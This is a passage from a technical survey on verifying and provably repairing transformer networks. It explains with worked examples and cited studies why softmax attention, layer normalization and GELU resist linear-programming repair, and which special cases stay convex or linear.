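Suppose the output must be at most 0.1. It is 0 at $x = 0$ and about 0.015 at $x = 6$, so the requirement holds at both ends. In between, the output rises to about 0.28 near $x = 1.28$ and exceeds 0.1 from about $x = 0.23$ to $x = 3.54$, more than half of the interval.

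Checking the ends of the interval therefore proves nothing about the points between them, unlike in a linear region of a piecewise-linear network. Dividing the interval into shorter pieces does not fix this, because the curve is not straight on any piece.

The output bends in this way because the score and the value change together. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that checking corners does work if the values are constant and each score varies independently within its own interval. To see why, hold all the scores but one constant and let $y$ be the exponential of the remaining score. The output then has the form

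$$\frac{v y + A}{y + D},$$

where $v$ is that token's value, and $A$ and $D > 0$ are constants. The derivative is $(vD - A)/(y+D)^2$, whose sign does not depend on $y$. The output therefore only rises or only falls as the score increases, and its extremes lie at the ends of the interval. Repeating the argument for each score leads to a corner of the box.

A box of $K$ scores has $2^K$ corners, but finding the smallest output requires checking only $K+1$ of them. These are the corners where the $k$ tokens with the lowest values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest, for $k$ from 0 to $K$.

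This result does not help in the example. The score of the first token ranges from −6 to 0, and its value ranges from 0 to 6. A method that uses only these ranges must allow for a score of 0 with a value of 6, which would give an output of 3. No input produces this combination, because the score is 0 only at $x = 0$ and the value is 6 only at $x = 6$. The bound of 3 is sound, but it is more than ten times the true maximum. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi list losing the link between scores and values among the remaining sources of looseness in their verifier.

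### Finding the worst case exactly

Ataei gives an exact method for heads with constant weights and a constant query. The output exceeds a number $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(v_j - \lambda) > 0.$$

Each term depends on only one token, so one can maximise the terms separately and add the results. The largest possible output is the value of $\lambda$ at which this total is zero.

In the example, the second token contributes $-\lambda$. The first contributes $e^{-x}(x - \lambda)$, which is largest at $x = 1 + \lambda$, where it equals $e^{-(1+\lambda)}$. The largest total is zero when $\lambda = e^{-(1+\lambda)}$, so the largest output is about 0.28, at $x \approx 1.28$. Attention with a constant query is therefore not especially hard to verify, even though the vertex argument fails for it.

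The method stops working when the query varies along with the keys, because a score then depends on two tokens and the terms are no longer separate. Ataei proves that finding the worst case is NP-hard for a head with only two tokens, each varying in a box, even if the values are constant. The proof translates the maximum-cut problem into a query-key product. That problem is to divide a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

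Approximating the worst case is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can bound it to within 1/200 of the output's range for every such head, even if the score varies only over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. These results concern the hardest instances, so a particular trained head may be easier.

If each token comes from an explicit list, such as the synonyms of a word, Ataei's method finds the exact worst case in polynomial time for any query by solving one constant-query problem for each candidate query. It does this even though the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so the number of possible inputs is not what makes the problem hard. A counterexample-guided repair loop could use this method to search for failures of a single head, but the result does not apply to a whole transformer, which has many heads and layers.

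### Attention has no global limit on its slope

Another way to cover a region is to test many points and bound how much the output can change between them. In the example, the slope is never steeper than 0.5. If the test points are 0.08 apart, every $x$ lies within 0.04 of one of them, so its output differs from the output at that point by at most 0.02. No tested output exceeds 0.279, so 76 points are enough to prove that the output stays below 0.3 on the whole interval. The proof requires a known bound on the slope, and the number of points needed grows exponentially with the input dimension.

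A function with such a limit is called Lipschitz continuous, and the smallest limit that holds everywhere is its Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded. The proof is easiest to follow when each of the $n$ tokens is a single number, the score is $a x_i x_j$ for some constant $a$, and the value is the token itself.

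If $x_i = 0$, all of this token's scores are 0, so its output is the plain average of the tokens. The derivative of the output with respect to $x_i$ is then

$$\frac{1}{n} + a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_n),$$

where the variance can be as large as one likes. With $a = 1$, the tokens 0, 10 and −10 give a slope of 67, and the tokens 0, 100 and −100 give a slope of about 6,667. A tiny increase in $x_i$ moves most of the attention to the distant positive token, and a tiny decrease moves it to the negative one.

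Attention does have a Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs. Layer normalization limits the size of the vectors it produces, so attention that receives normalized inputs has such a constant. But *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, explains that the known bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. The slope also depends on the query and key weights, represented here by $a$. A repair that changes these weights can make the output steeper, so a Lipschitz bound calculated before the repair may not hold afterwards.

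Kim and colleagues propose L2 attention, an alternative that is Lipschitz on all inputs. It calculates each score from the squared distance between the query and the key, and uses the same matrix to compute both. The Lipschitz property makes sampling arguments possible, but L2 attention is no easier to repair with linear programming, because the scores are still quadratic in the tokens and still pass through a softmax.

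### Good repairs do not form a convex set

Unknown query or key weights cause trouble even at a single input. Suppose that the tokens have constant values $v_j$ and that the output must be at most $c$:

$$\frac{\sum_j v_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} \le c.$$

The denominator is positive, so multiplying by it gives

$$\sum_j (v_j - c)\, e^{s_j} \le 0.$$

This is a sum of exponentials of the scores, with positive coefficients for tokens whose values are above $c$ and negative coefficients for those whose values are below it.

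For another invented example, take three tokens with values 1, 0 and 0. Let $c = 0.5$ and keep the first score at 0. The requirement becomes

$$e^{s_2} + e^{s_3} \ge 1.$$

| Second score | Third score | Output | At most 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −5 | 0.47 | Yes |
| −5 | 0.1 | 0.47 | Yes |
| −2.45 | −2.45 | 0.85 | No |

The scores in the last row are the average of those in the first two. Moving attention from the first token to either the second or the third repairs the network, but the averaged scores leave most of the attention on the first token.

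The same failure occurs in the weights. Let the tokens be $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and let the query be the constant 1. The key matrix then has a single row, whose entries are the three scores. The key matrices $(0, 0.1, -5)$ and $(0, -5, 0.1)$ are both good repairs, but their average is not.

The solutions of a linear program form a convex set: any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. The good repairs do not form a convex set, so no linear program can have exactly those repairs as its solutions. Adding auxiliary variables does not help, because the possible values of the original unknowns still form a convex set.

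ReLU networks can also have a non-convex set of good repairs, because different repairs may switch different neurons on. But at a single input, if the repair changes only one layer of weights, the set is a finite union of polytopes, at most one for each activation pattern, so APRNN can choose a pattern and solve a linear program for it. With softmax, the boundary $e^{s_2} + e^{s_3} = 1$ is a curve, so no finite union of polytopes matches the set exactly.

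A linear program can still describe part of the set. The average of two exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so every pair of scores with

$$s_2 + s_3 \ge -2\ln 2 \approx -1.39$$

meets the requirement. Using this inequality in place of the original one gives a sound method, but it excludes both of the good repairs in the table, whose scores add up to −4.9.

The linear inequality can also make the repair larger than necessary. Suppose that both scores start at −3 and the repair minimises the total change in them. The smallest repair raises one score to about −0.05, a change of 2.95. The linear inequality requires a total change of 4.61, 56% more. Methods that place linear bounds on the softmax incur losses of this kind in return for a problem they can solve.

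### When the constraint is convex

The requirement "at most $c$" does give a convex set of scores if only one token has a value below $c$. Call this token $m$. Dividing the inequality by $e^{s_m}$ gives

$$\sum_{j \ne m} (v_j - c)\, e^{s_j - s_m} \le c - v_m.$$

The coefficients on the left are all nonnegative, so the left side is a convex function. The points where a convex function is below a constant form a convex set.

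Two other cases are trivial. If no value is above $c$, every choice of scores meets the requirement. If no value is below $c$ and at least one is above it, no choice does. In every remaining case, at least two values are below $c$ and at least one is above it, and the set is not convex if the repair can choose the scores freely. For the requirement "at least $c$", the same rule applies with "above" and "below" exchanged.

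For example, requiring a head to give at least 90% of its attention to a particular token is a convex constraint, but requiring it to give that token at most half is non-convex if there are at least two other tokens, because any of them could receive the rest.

A convex constraint is not necessarily linear. With two tokens whose values lie on either side of $c$, $v_1$ above and $v_2$ below, taking logarithms gives

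$$s_1 - s_2 \le \ln\frac{c - v_2}{v_1 - c},$$

which is a linear inequality. With more tokens the boundary is generally curved, and the exact problem requires a solver for exponential cones, a type of convex constraint that can represent exponentials. Ataei notes that standard methods handle such constraints in polynomial time. An exact repair may therefore be practical in the convex case, although a linear program cannot find it.

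The repair may change the query matrix or the key matrix but not both, because constraints that are convex in the scores stay convex in the weights only if the scores are linear in the weights being changed. Suppose the difference between two scores is $w_q w_k$ and must be at least 1. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both satisfy this, but their average, $(0, 0)$, does not.

Editing several heads at once makes the convex case rarer. With two heads, clearing the denominators produces one exponential for every pair of tokens, one token from each head. The argument above then applies only if at most one pair has values that sum to less than $c$. A block of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, so a repair that changed all of them for a 100-token input would give an inequality with $10^{24}$ terms.

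### Sparsemax

A natural response is to replace the softmax with a piecewise-linear function. Sparsemax is one such function. It subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero,

$$p_j = \max(s_j - \tau,\, 0),$$

with $\tau$ chosen so that the weights add up to 1. With two tokens, the first weight is $(1 + s_1 - s_2)/2$, cut off at 0 and 1.

In *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), Liao, Cheng and colleagues replaced softmax with sparsemax so that they could verify a small transformer exactly. The network predicts whether a car is about to leave its lane from ten time steps of driving data, each with 14 measurements. In classification, the accuracy of the sparsemax versions was within 0.4 percentage points of that of the softmax versions.

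The verification problem was still not linear. Binary variables can encode how the scores are sorted and which attention weights are positive, but the problem also contains products of queries with keys and of attention weights with values. Liao and colleagues therefore needed a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, which allows both binary variables and products of unknowns. A mixed-integer linear program was enough for a comparable network with ordinary ReLU layers in place of attention.

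The transformer had one layer, and only the last of the ten time steps could vary. Even so, the program had about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables. On five test inputs, the solver took 2,367 seconds on average, and some runs reached the one-hour limit. Tightening the bounds on the sparsemax outputs and starting the search near the original input reduced the average to 223 seconds. The largest networks in the study had roughly 1,600 neurons. All of these runs verified networks with fixed weights and did not search for new weights.

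The earlier example shows why the products matter. With scores $-x$ and 0 and values $x$ and 0, sparsemax gives the output

$$\frac{x(1-x)}{2} \quad \text{for } 0 \le x \le 1,$$

and 0 for larger $x$. The attention weights are now linear on each of the intervals $[0, 1]$ and $[1, 6]$, and the output is 0 at all of their ends. At $x = 0.5$, however, it is 0.125, which still violates the requirement of at most 0.1. The exponential has gone, but a weight that falls with $x$ multiplies a value that rises with $x$, so the output is quadratic.

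Sparsemax does help with point repair. At a single input, if the repair changes only the query matrix or only the key matrix, the scores are linear in the unknowns and the values are constant, so the output is piecewise linear in the unknowns. In the three-token example, the set of good repairs is still not convex, but it is a finite union of polytopes. A repair tool could choose which tokens receive attention and solve a linear program for that choice, much as APRNN does with active neurons.

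### ReLU attention

ReLU attention simplifies the formula further by replacing $p_{ij}$ with $\max(s_{ij}, 0)$. The weights no longer have to add up to 1, so there is no denominator linking the tokens. *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (2023) divides the result by the number of tokens. In image models trained on ImageNet-21k, this version approached or matched softmax attention as the models grew larger. These models also apply layer normalization to the queries and keys, which adds another nonlinear step.

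*Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* (Lai, Lim and Liu, 2024) shows that attention is piecewise cubic in its input when ReLU replaces softmax. Each score is a product of two linear functions of the input, so it is quadratic. ReLU leaves the score unchanged where it is positive and makes it zero elsewhere. Multiplying by the value, which is linear in the input, makes the output cubic. The pieces meet where a quadratic score changes sign. These boundaries are generally curved, so the pieces need not be polytopes.

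Stacking layers makes this worse. Lai and colleagues show that a transformer with $t$ layers of ReLU attention is piecewise polynomial with degree at most $3^t$, which is 531,441 for 12 layers. Their analysis leaves out layer normalization, which is not piecewise polynomial.

With ReLU attention, point repair is close to the familiar problem for ReLU networks. At a single input, the output of a head is

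$$\frac{1}{n} W_O \sum_j \max(s_{ij}, 0)\, v_j,$$

which has the same form as a layer of $n$ ReLU neurons with inputs $s_{ij}$. If the repair changes only the query matrix or only the key matrix, choosing the sign of each score makes the problem a linear program. If it changes both, the products of unknown weights return. Region repair still has to deal with the cubic dependence on the input.

To use either substitute on an existing softmax model, someone would first have to replace the softmax and retrain the model, which might change its behaviour far more than the repair itself. Liao and colleagues also had to simplify layer normalization, subtracting the mean but not dividing by the standard deviation, before their exact encoding would work well.

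## Layer normalization: division by a quantity that the repair changes

The division by the standard deviation, which Liao and colleagues dropped, is the only nonlinear step in layer normalization. Subtracting the mean is linear, and the learned parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$ only rescale and shift each entry. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that one can fold these three steps into the neighbouring layers of a trained model, but that the division must be recomputed for every input.

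### Why the layer has no linear pieces

Write $\bar r$ for the vector $r$ after subtraction of its mean. Leaving $\gamma$ and $\beta$ aside, each output of the layer is

$$n_i = \frac{\bar r_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j \bar r_j^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

The numerator is linear in $r$ and the denominator is the square root of a quadratic. A repair that changes $r$ changes both.

With two entries, the output depends only on their difference $t = r_1 - r_2$:

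$$n_1 = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + 4\epsilon}}, \qquad n_2 = -n_1.$$

If $\epsilon$ were zero, layer normalization would turn every two-entry vector with unequal entries into either $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$. For example, $(2.9, 3)$ would become $(-1, 1)$, and $(3.1, 3)$ would become $(1, -1)$. Even a small range of inputs around equal entries therefore produces both outputs, such as when each entry can be anywhere from 0.99 to 1.01.

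The constant $\epsilon$ turns the jump into a steep slope. Where the two entries are equal, $n_1$ rises at a rate of $1/(2\sqrt{\epsilon})$ as the first entry increases. This rate is about 158 for $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the value in GPT-2's released code, and 500,000 for $\epsilon = 10^{-12}$, the value in BERT's. Over the box just described, $n_1$ still ranges from −0.95 to 0.95 with the larger constant, and from almost −1 to almost 1 with the smaller one.

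The slope is much gentler when the entries are not nearly equal. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) writes the scale factor as $(\sigma^2 + \epsilon)^{-1/2}$, which is about 1 when the variance is 1. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) reports that the standard deviation inside GPT-2 varies little between inputs, except at the first token and at end-of-text markers, where it is much larger. Nearly equal entries are thus a worst case, but a proof for a whole region has to rule them out.

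The layer is also curved away from equality. Take any vector with unequal entries and multiply its deviations from the mean by a factor $s > 0$. The output becomes

$$\frac{s\,\bar r}{\sqrt{s^2\sigma^2 + \epsilon}},$$

which rises with $s$ and flattens towards a limit without being straight on any interval. Every region of inputs with some volume contains part of such a line, so the layer is not affine on any of them.

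As with attention, checking a constraint only at the ends of an interval can miss a violation between them. Suppose the first normalized entry of the vector $(1, t, -t)$ must be at most 1 for $t$ between −3 and 3. The entry is about 0.27 at both ends but about 1.41 at $t = 0$. Only the divisor causes this change, because the first entry and the mean don't depend on $t$. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), which certifies changes to small transformers, uses an exact solver for a ReLU network but bounds for models with softmax and layer normalization.

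### What survives at a single input

The results in this part and the next follow from the formula by elementary algebra and do not come from the repair literature.

At a single input, parameters that act after the division cause no difficulty. If everything before them stays fixed, the normalized vector $n$ is constant, so the layer's output is linear in $\gamma$ and $\beta$. If the repair also leaves $\gamma$ and $\beta$ fixed, the input to any later activation function is linear in the matrix that follows the layer.

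Now suppose that the repair changes the matrix just before the division. In the layout of BERT, this could be the second feed-forward matrix $W_2$, which gives $r = h + W_2 g + b_2$ with $h$ and $g$ constant. The vector $\bar r$ is then linear in $W_2$, up to a constant. Let the requirement be that a linear readout of the normalized vector is at least a threshold, $c \cdot n \ge \tau$. The divisor is positive, so multiplying by it gives

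$$c \cdot \bar r \ \ge\ \tau \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\|\bar r\|^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The root is the length of a vector that depends linearly on the unknowns, with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ as one extra entry. The sign of the threshold decides what kind of constraint this is:

- If $\tau$ is positive, the inequality requires a length to be no greater than a linear expression. This is a second-order cone constraint. It is convex, and standard solvers handle such constraints in polynomial time, although a linear program cannot express it exactly.
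- If $\tau$ is zero, the root disappears and the constraint is linear.
- If $\tau$ is negative, the inequality is reversed. The forbidden vectors form a convex set and the permitted ones are everything outside it, which is not convex unless nothing is forbidden.

For a requirement of the form "at most", the positive and negative cases are reversed. A repair that can change the bias $b_2$ freely can produce either $(1, 3, -3)$ or $(1, -3, 3)$ from the earlier example. Both vectors satisfy "the first normalized entry is at most 1", but their average, $(1, 0, 0)$, does not. This requirement therefore gives a non-convex set, while "at least 1" gives a convex one.

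A negative threshold is the least demanding of the three but gives the hardest constraint. Replacing it with zero gives a linear program that is sound, because any vector with $c \cdot \bar r \ge 0$ also meets the original requirement, but that excludes some valid repairs.

Tangents are a poor substitute for layer normalization itself. In the two-entry case with $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the vector $(1, 3)$ gives a first output of almost −1, and the slope with respect to the first entry is only about 0.000005. Raising the output to 0 would require increasing the first entry by about 200,000 in the decoupled network of Sotoudeh and Thakur, which follows the tangent, but by only 2 in the ordinary network.

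### A linear program behind the final normalization

The most useful case is the last normalization before the output head, the matrix that produces the scores. Let $u_y$ and $b_y$ be the head's weights and bias for the correct label $y$, and $u_t$ and $b_t$ those for a rival $t$. Requiring the correct label to win by a margin of at least $m$ means

$$(u_y - u_t)\cdot(\gamma \odot n) \ \ge\ m - (u_y - u_t)\cdot\beta - (b_y - b_t).$$

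The right side is the threshold $\tau$, which contains only known numbers, so before solving anything a user can tell which kind of constraint each rival label will produce.

RMSNorm has no $\beta$, and the output heads of many recent language models have no bias. If the requirement also sets no margin, the threshold is zero. Both scores have the same positive divisor, so dividing by it cannot change which one is larger. The constraint becomes

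$$(u_y - u_t)\cdot(\gamma \odot r) \ \ge\ 0, \qquad r = h + W_{\text{down}}\,g,$$

where $h$ is now the vector that the residual connection adds back. This is linear in $W_{\text{down}}$, the last matrix before the final normalization. Point repair of that matrix is an exact linear program with one inequality for each rival label, and if the program has no solution, no change to that matrix can meet the requirement.

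The result holds only if the two scores come from the same position in the text, because each position has its own divisor. A requirement may still cover several positions, such as every token of a prescribed answer, as long as it compares scores within each one. The last feed-forward layer acts on each token separately, so editing it at one position does not affect another. Everything before $W_{\text{down}}$ must stay frozen to keep $h$ and $g$ constant. The head and $\gamma$ must also stay frozen, because otherwise unknowns would multiply each other.

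Because there is no margin, the smallest repair of a wrong answer stops at the boundary, where the two scores are equal. Requiring a positive gap before the division is still a linear constraint, but the gap after the division depends on the repaired vector. Suppose that $r = (1, 2)$, $\gamma$ has no effect, and the scores are the two normalized entries. Raising the first entry to 2 produces a tie. Raising it to 2.2 gives a gap of 0.2 before the division and about 0.095 after it. A requirement such as "the model gives this token a probability of at least 90%" constrains the gap after the division, so it falls under the cone constraints.

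Deeper in the network, the divisor does not cancel. A positive factor passes unchanged through a ReLU or a matrix without a bias, but not through GELU or a softmax, where doubling the inputs does not double the outputs. In models that normalize the input to each half of a block, the residual connection also adds the unnormalized vector to a result computed from the normalized one, so the divisor affects only one term of the sum. In BERT, the divisor does not cancel even at the last normalization, because that layer adds $\beta$ after dividing.

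A related argument covers small changes to the vector just before the output head. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses BandNorm, a piecewise-linear normalization, and also considers a version with no final normalization. In that version, if every entry of the final vector may change by up to $\delta$, the decision for label $y$ is safe exactly when its lead over each rival $t$ exceeds $\delta\,\|u_y - u_t\|_1$, where the norm is the sum of the absolute differences between the two labels' weights. The same test would work with a final RMSNorm if the head has no bias and $\gamma$ is folded into its weights. However, the test doesn't directly cover changes to the input text, which affect this vector through the earlier layers.

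### Freezing the divisor

A simple approximation holds the divisor at its value before the change. Ataei does this when certifying how much an attention head contributes directly to the margin between two scores. Many researchers who study the inner workings of language models make the same approximation.

Baroni and colleagues measured the error from freezing the divisor in GPT-2 Small's final normalization. They removed each attention head's contribution, one head at a time, from the vector entering that normalization, and compared the actual change in the correct next token's score with the change predicted using a frozen divisor. Over 1,000 texts, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. Removing a whole head is a larger change than many repairs would make, so the error for a small repair may be lower. But a guarantee proved with a frozen divisor holds only for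 the approximation, unless a separate argument bounds the change in the divisor.

### Networks trained without the division

The alternative is to change the network itself. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained small sentiment classifiers with standard layer normalization and with a version that only subtracts the mean. For each, they computed a certified radius, a distance within which changes to word vectors provably leave the label unchanged, and an upper bound on the true radius. The figures below are averages for Euclidean distance, with the standard version first in each pair.

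| Data and number of layers | Accuracy | Certified radius | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 91.7% / 91.5% | 0.019 / 0.483 | 15.4 / 1.0 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 92.0% / 91.5% | 0.002 / 0.149 | 15.5 / 1.1 |
| SST, 1 layer | 83.0% / 83.2% | 0.013 / 0.454 | 15.6 / 0.7 |
| SST, 2 layers | 82.5% / 83.5% | 0.003 / 0.315 | 15.6 / 0.6 |

Removing the division lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point and increased the certified radius at least 25-fold. Networks without any normalization gave similar results.

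The certified radii alone do not show that the simpler networks are more robust. The simpler networks' upper bounds are about 14 to 25 times lower, so the standard networks may tolerate larger changes. The ratio of the certified radius to the upper bound is more informative. For the one-layer Yelp classifier, it is 0.13% with the division and 48% without it.

Shi and colleagues attribute the loose bounds to the variance. If an entry of $\bar r$ may be either positive or negative, the best linear lower bound on its square is zero. When this happens for many entries, the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes very small and the bound on the output very large. In an invented example, the vector $(t, 1-t, -t, t-1)$, with $t$ between −0.5 and 1.5, always has mean 0. Each entry can be zero, but not all at once, and the standard deviation never falls below 0.5. A method that bounds each square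 separately must still allow for a divisor as small as $\sqrt{\epsilon} \approx 0.003$, which gives an upper bound of about 474 on the first output, compared with a true maximum of 1.41.

Part of this loss is avoidable, because no normalized entry can exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$. If one entry deviates from the mean by $a$, the other deviations must sum to $-a$, so the variance is at least $a^2/(d-1)$. In the example, this caps the output at 1.73. The size of the gap therefore depends on the verifier as well as the layer, and later verifiers are tighter. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) reports average certified radii 28 times larger than the previous best.

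Subtracting the mean without dividing makes layer normalization linear, so it no longer obstructs linear-programming repair. However, the evidence that this preserves accuracy comes from networks with one or two layers. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) warns that removing normalization from image transformers may seriously reduce their performance.

### Dynamic Tanh

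Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, trained large transformers with a different replacement, Dynamic Tanh:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is a single learned number. They got the idea from plotting the inputs and outputs of layer normalization in trained models. For any one token the points lie on a straight line, because all its entries have the same divisor. Different tokens have lines of different slopes, and in the later layers these together form an S-shaped curve like tanh. About 99% of the points lie on the nearly straight middle part, and the layer squashes the rest.

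Models lost almost no accuracy with Dynamic Tanh. An image transformer of "Base" size scored 82.5% on ImageNet with Dynamic Tanh and 82.3% with layer normalization. LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, had the same average score on 15 tasks as their RMSNorm counterparts, and their training loss was at most 0.01 higher. These language models needed some adjustment, including a specially chosen starting value for $\alpha$. The largest image generator did slightly worse with Dynamic Tanh. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that a similar function, $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x + s)$, outperforms both layer normalization and Dynamic Tanh.

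Dynamic Tanh is easier to bound than layer normalization because each output depends on only one entry and the slope of $\tanh(\alpha x)$ never exceeds $\alpha$, whereas the slope of layer normalization can reach hundreds or more. Tanh also has a well-studied linear relaxation. But it is curved, so the network still has no linear regions, and the exact result for the final RMSNorm no longer applies. Suppose that the margin is $0.5y_2 - y_1$, where $y$ is the layer's output. For the input $(3, 9)$, RMSNorm gives a positive margin, because it divides both entries by the same positive number and $4.5 - 3$ is positive. Dynamic Tanh with $\alpha = 1/3$ gives $0.5\tanh(3) - \tanh(1) \approx -0.26$. The sign changes because tanh shrinks the two entries by different factors. A model with a final RMSNorm is therefore a better starting point for exact point repair of the last matrix.

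### Removing normalization from a trained model

Dynamic Tanh requires training a new model. Heimersheim instead replaced the standard deviation in every layer normalization of the trained GPT-2 Small with a constant. Replacing them all at once broke the model beyond recovery. Replacing them one layer at a time worked, with some fine-tuning after each step. The process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on a single GPU.

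The usual measure of the damage is cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the token that comes next. On web text similar to GPT-2's training data, the modified model had a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that Heimersheim had fine-tuned for just as long with normalization in place, so it gave the right token about 3% less probability on average. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, accuracy was 29.5% instead of 30.0%, but guessing scores 25%, so the test has little room to reveal damage. On The Pile, a more varied set of texts, the loss gap was 0.05, which Heimersheim estimates is the increase expected from shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

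Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On the web text, the loss was between 0.014 and 0.067 higher than for equally fine-tuned models with normalization, and further fine-tuning did not close the gap. On The Pile, however, the largest model had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original.

A few texts caused nearly all of this, since the median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. When Baroni and colleagues left out texts containing tokens absent from the fine-tuning data, the average fell to 2.40. A likely explanation is that a constant divisor, unlike normalization, does not limit the size of the vector that reaches the output head. On unfamiliar input, the scores can then become so large that the model assigns nearly all the probability to a wrong token. Provable repair is meant to prevent such rare failures,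 so a low average loss is not enough to show that removing normalization first is safe.

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) raises a theoretical objection to removing layer normalization, arguing that it not only stabilises training but is also crucial to what the following attention layer can express. The GPT-2 results show that language models of this size can work without layer normalization, but they do not refute the argument, because fine-tuning may have moved the lost function into other weights.

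If layer normalization divides by constants, the model's scores are linear in the last feed-forward matrix, whatever the biases, so a linear program can also enforce a specified margin at a single input. The softmax and GELU are still obstacles to editing earlier matrices or covering a region of inputs.

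## GELU and gated activations: curvature without linear pieces

GELU comes between the two matrices of the feed-forward network, so it complicates any repair that edits the first matrix. These matrices matter because the feed-forward layers hold more of a language model's parameters than any other part (Lomeli, Groudiev et al., 2026, *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*).

### The shape of GELU

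GELU is the function $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), which introduced the function, motivates it with a neuron that passes on its input $z$ with probability $\Phi(z)$ and otherwise outputs 0. The neuron's average output is $z\,\Phi(z)$. ReLU instead follows a fixed rule, passing on positive inputs and outputting 0 for negative ones.

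Let $\varphi$ be the standard normal density, the familiar bell curve. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives the first two derivatives:

$$\mathrm{GELU}'(z) = \Phi(z) + z\,\varphi(z), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}''(z) = \varphi(z)\,(2 - z^2).$$

GELU's slope is zero at only one point, near $z = -0.75$, where the function reaches its minimum of about −0.17. Its second derivative is positive between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$, negative outside that range, and zero only at $\pm\sqrt2$, so GELU is not exactly straight on any interval, even far from zero.

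### Which arguments fail

APRNN, the repair tool of Tao and colleagues, keeps each neuron on one linear piece of its activation function, and GELU has no linear pieces. Treating GELU as $z$ above 3 and as 0 below −3 introduces an error of at most 0.0041 per neuron, but across 3,000 neurons with output weights of 0.05, these errors could add up to 0.6.

Moving the cut-offs to ±5 reduces that total to about 0.0002, but it forces the neurons' inputs even further from their usual range. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* states that neuron inputs tend to follow a normal distribution, and about 99.7% of standard normal values lie between −3 and 3. A repair that pushes every input outside this range has to change the network a great deal.

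PRDNN, Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool, needs a list of linear regions for region repair, and a GELU network generally has none. Checking the ends of an interval is not enough even for a single GELU neuron. Suppose its output must be at least −0.1 for every input from −3 to 0. The output is about −0.004 at −3 and 0 at 0, but it falls below −0.1 for inputs between about −1.50 and −0.25. A ReLU neuron would output 0 throughout the interval.

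This failure occurs because GELU is not monotone. For one neuron, it is enough to check the point −0.75 as well as the two ends, but a sum of neurons can have its extremes elsewhere. For example, $\mathrm{GELU}(x) + \mathrm{GELU}(-x)$ is smallest at $x = 0$, where neither term is at its minimum.

For a single fixed input, editing the second feed-forward matrix keeps the block's output linear in the unknowns, because the GELU outputs are constant. Editing the first matrix puts the unknowns inside GELU. A condition on one neuron's output still reduces to limits on its input. For example, an output of at most −0.1 requires an input between about −1.50 and −0.25. But the network's output depends on a weighted sum of many neurons' outputs, so the boundary of the set of good repairs is generally curved.

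Sotoudeh and Thakur's decoupled network makes the problem linear again by using tangents, but these can be misleading. When a neuron's input is −0.75, GELU's tangent is flat, so the linear program treats changes to the neuron's incoming weights as having no effect. In the ordinary network, raising that input by 2 would raise the neuron's output by about 1.3.

### Why GELU is the mildest of the three obstacles

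GELU stays close to ReLU. The difference between them is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{GELU}(z) = |z|\,\Phi(-|z|),$$

which is never negative and never exceeds 0.17. It peaks near $z = \pm 0.75$ and falls to about 0.05 at ±2 and 0.0001 at ±4. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) likewise describes the two functions as similar overall but different within a few standard deviations of zero.

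This limit holds for every input and every choice of weights, so it remains valid while a repair is still searching for the weights. A short argument, not taken from the repair literature, shows how to use it. Suppose the output of a layer is $\sum_i c_i\,\mathrm{GELU}(z_i)$, with constant $c_i$, and must be at least $\tau$. Replacing GELU with ReLU overstates each term with a positive $c_i$ by at most $0.17c_i$ and never overstates a term with a negative one. The requirement therefore holds whenever

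$$\sum_i c_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i) \ \ge\ \tau + 0.17\sum_{c_i > 0} c_i.$$

A tool such as APRNN could repair a ReLU copy of the layer to meet this stricter condition, either at single inputs or over a polytope of vectors entering the layer. The repaired weights would then satisfy the original requirement when the layer uses GELU.

The method is sound but very conservative for wide layers. With 1,500 positive output weights of 0.05, the condition is stricter than the original requirement by almost 13. A practical method has to use the range of each neuron's input to tighten its bounds.

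Such bounds are easy to find because GELU takes a single number as its input. Between −1 and 1 the curve bends upwards, so it lies below the line joining its endpoints and above its tangent at zero:

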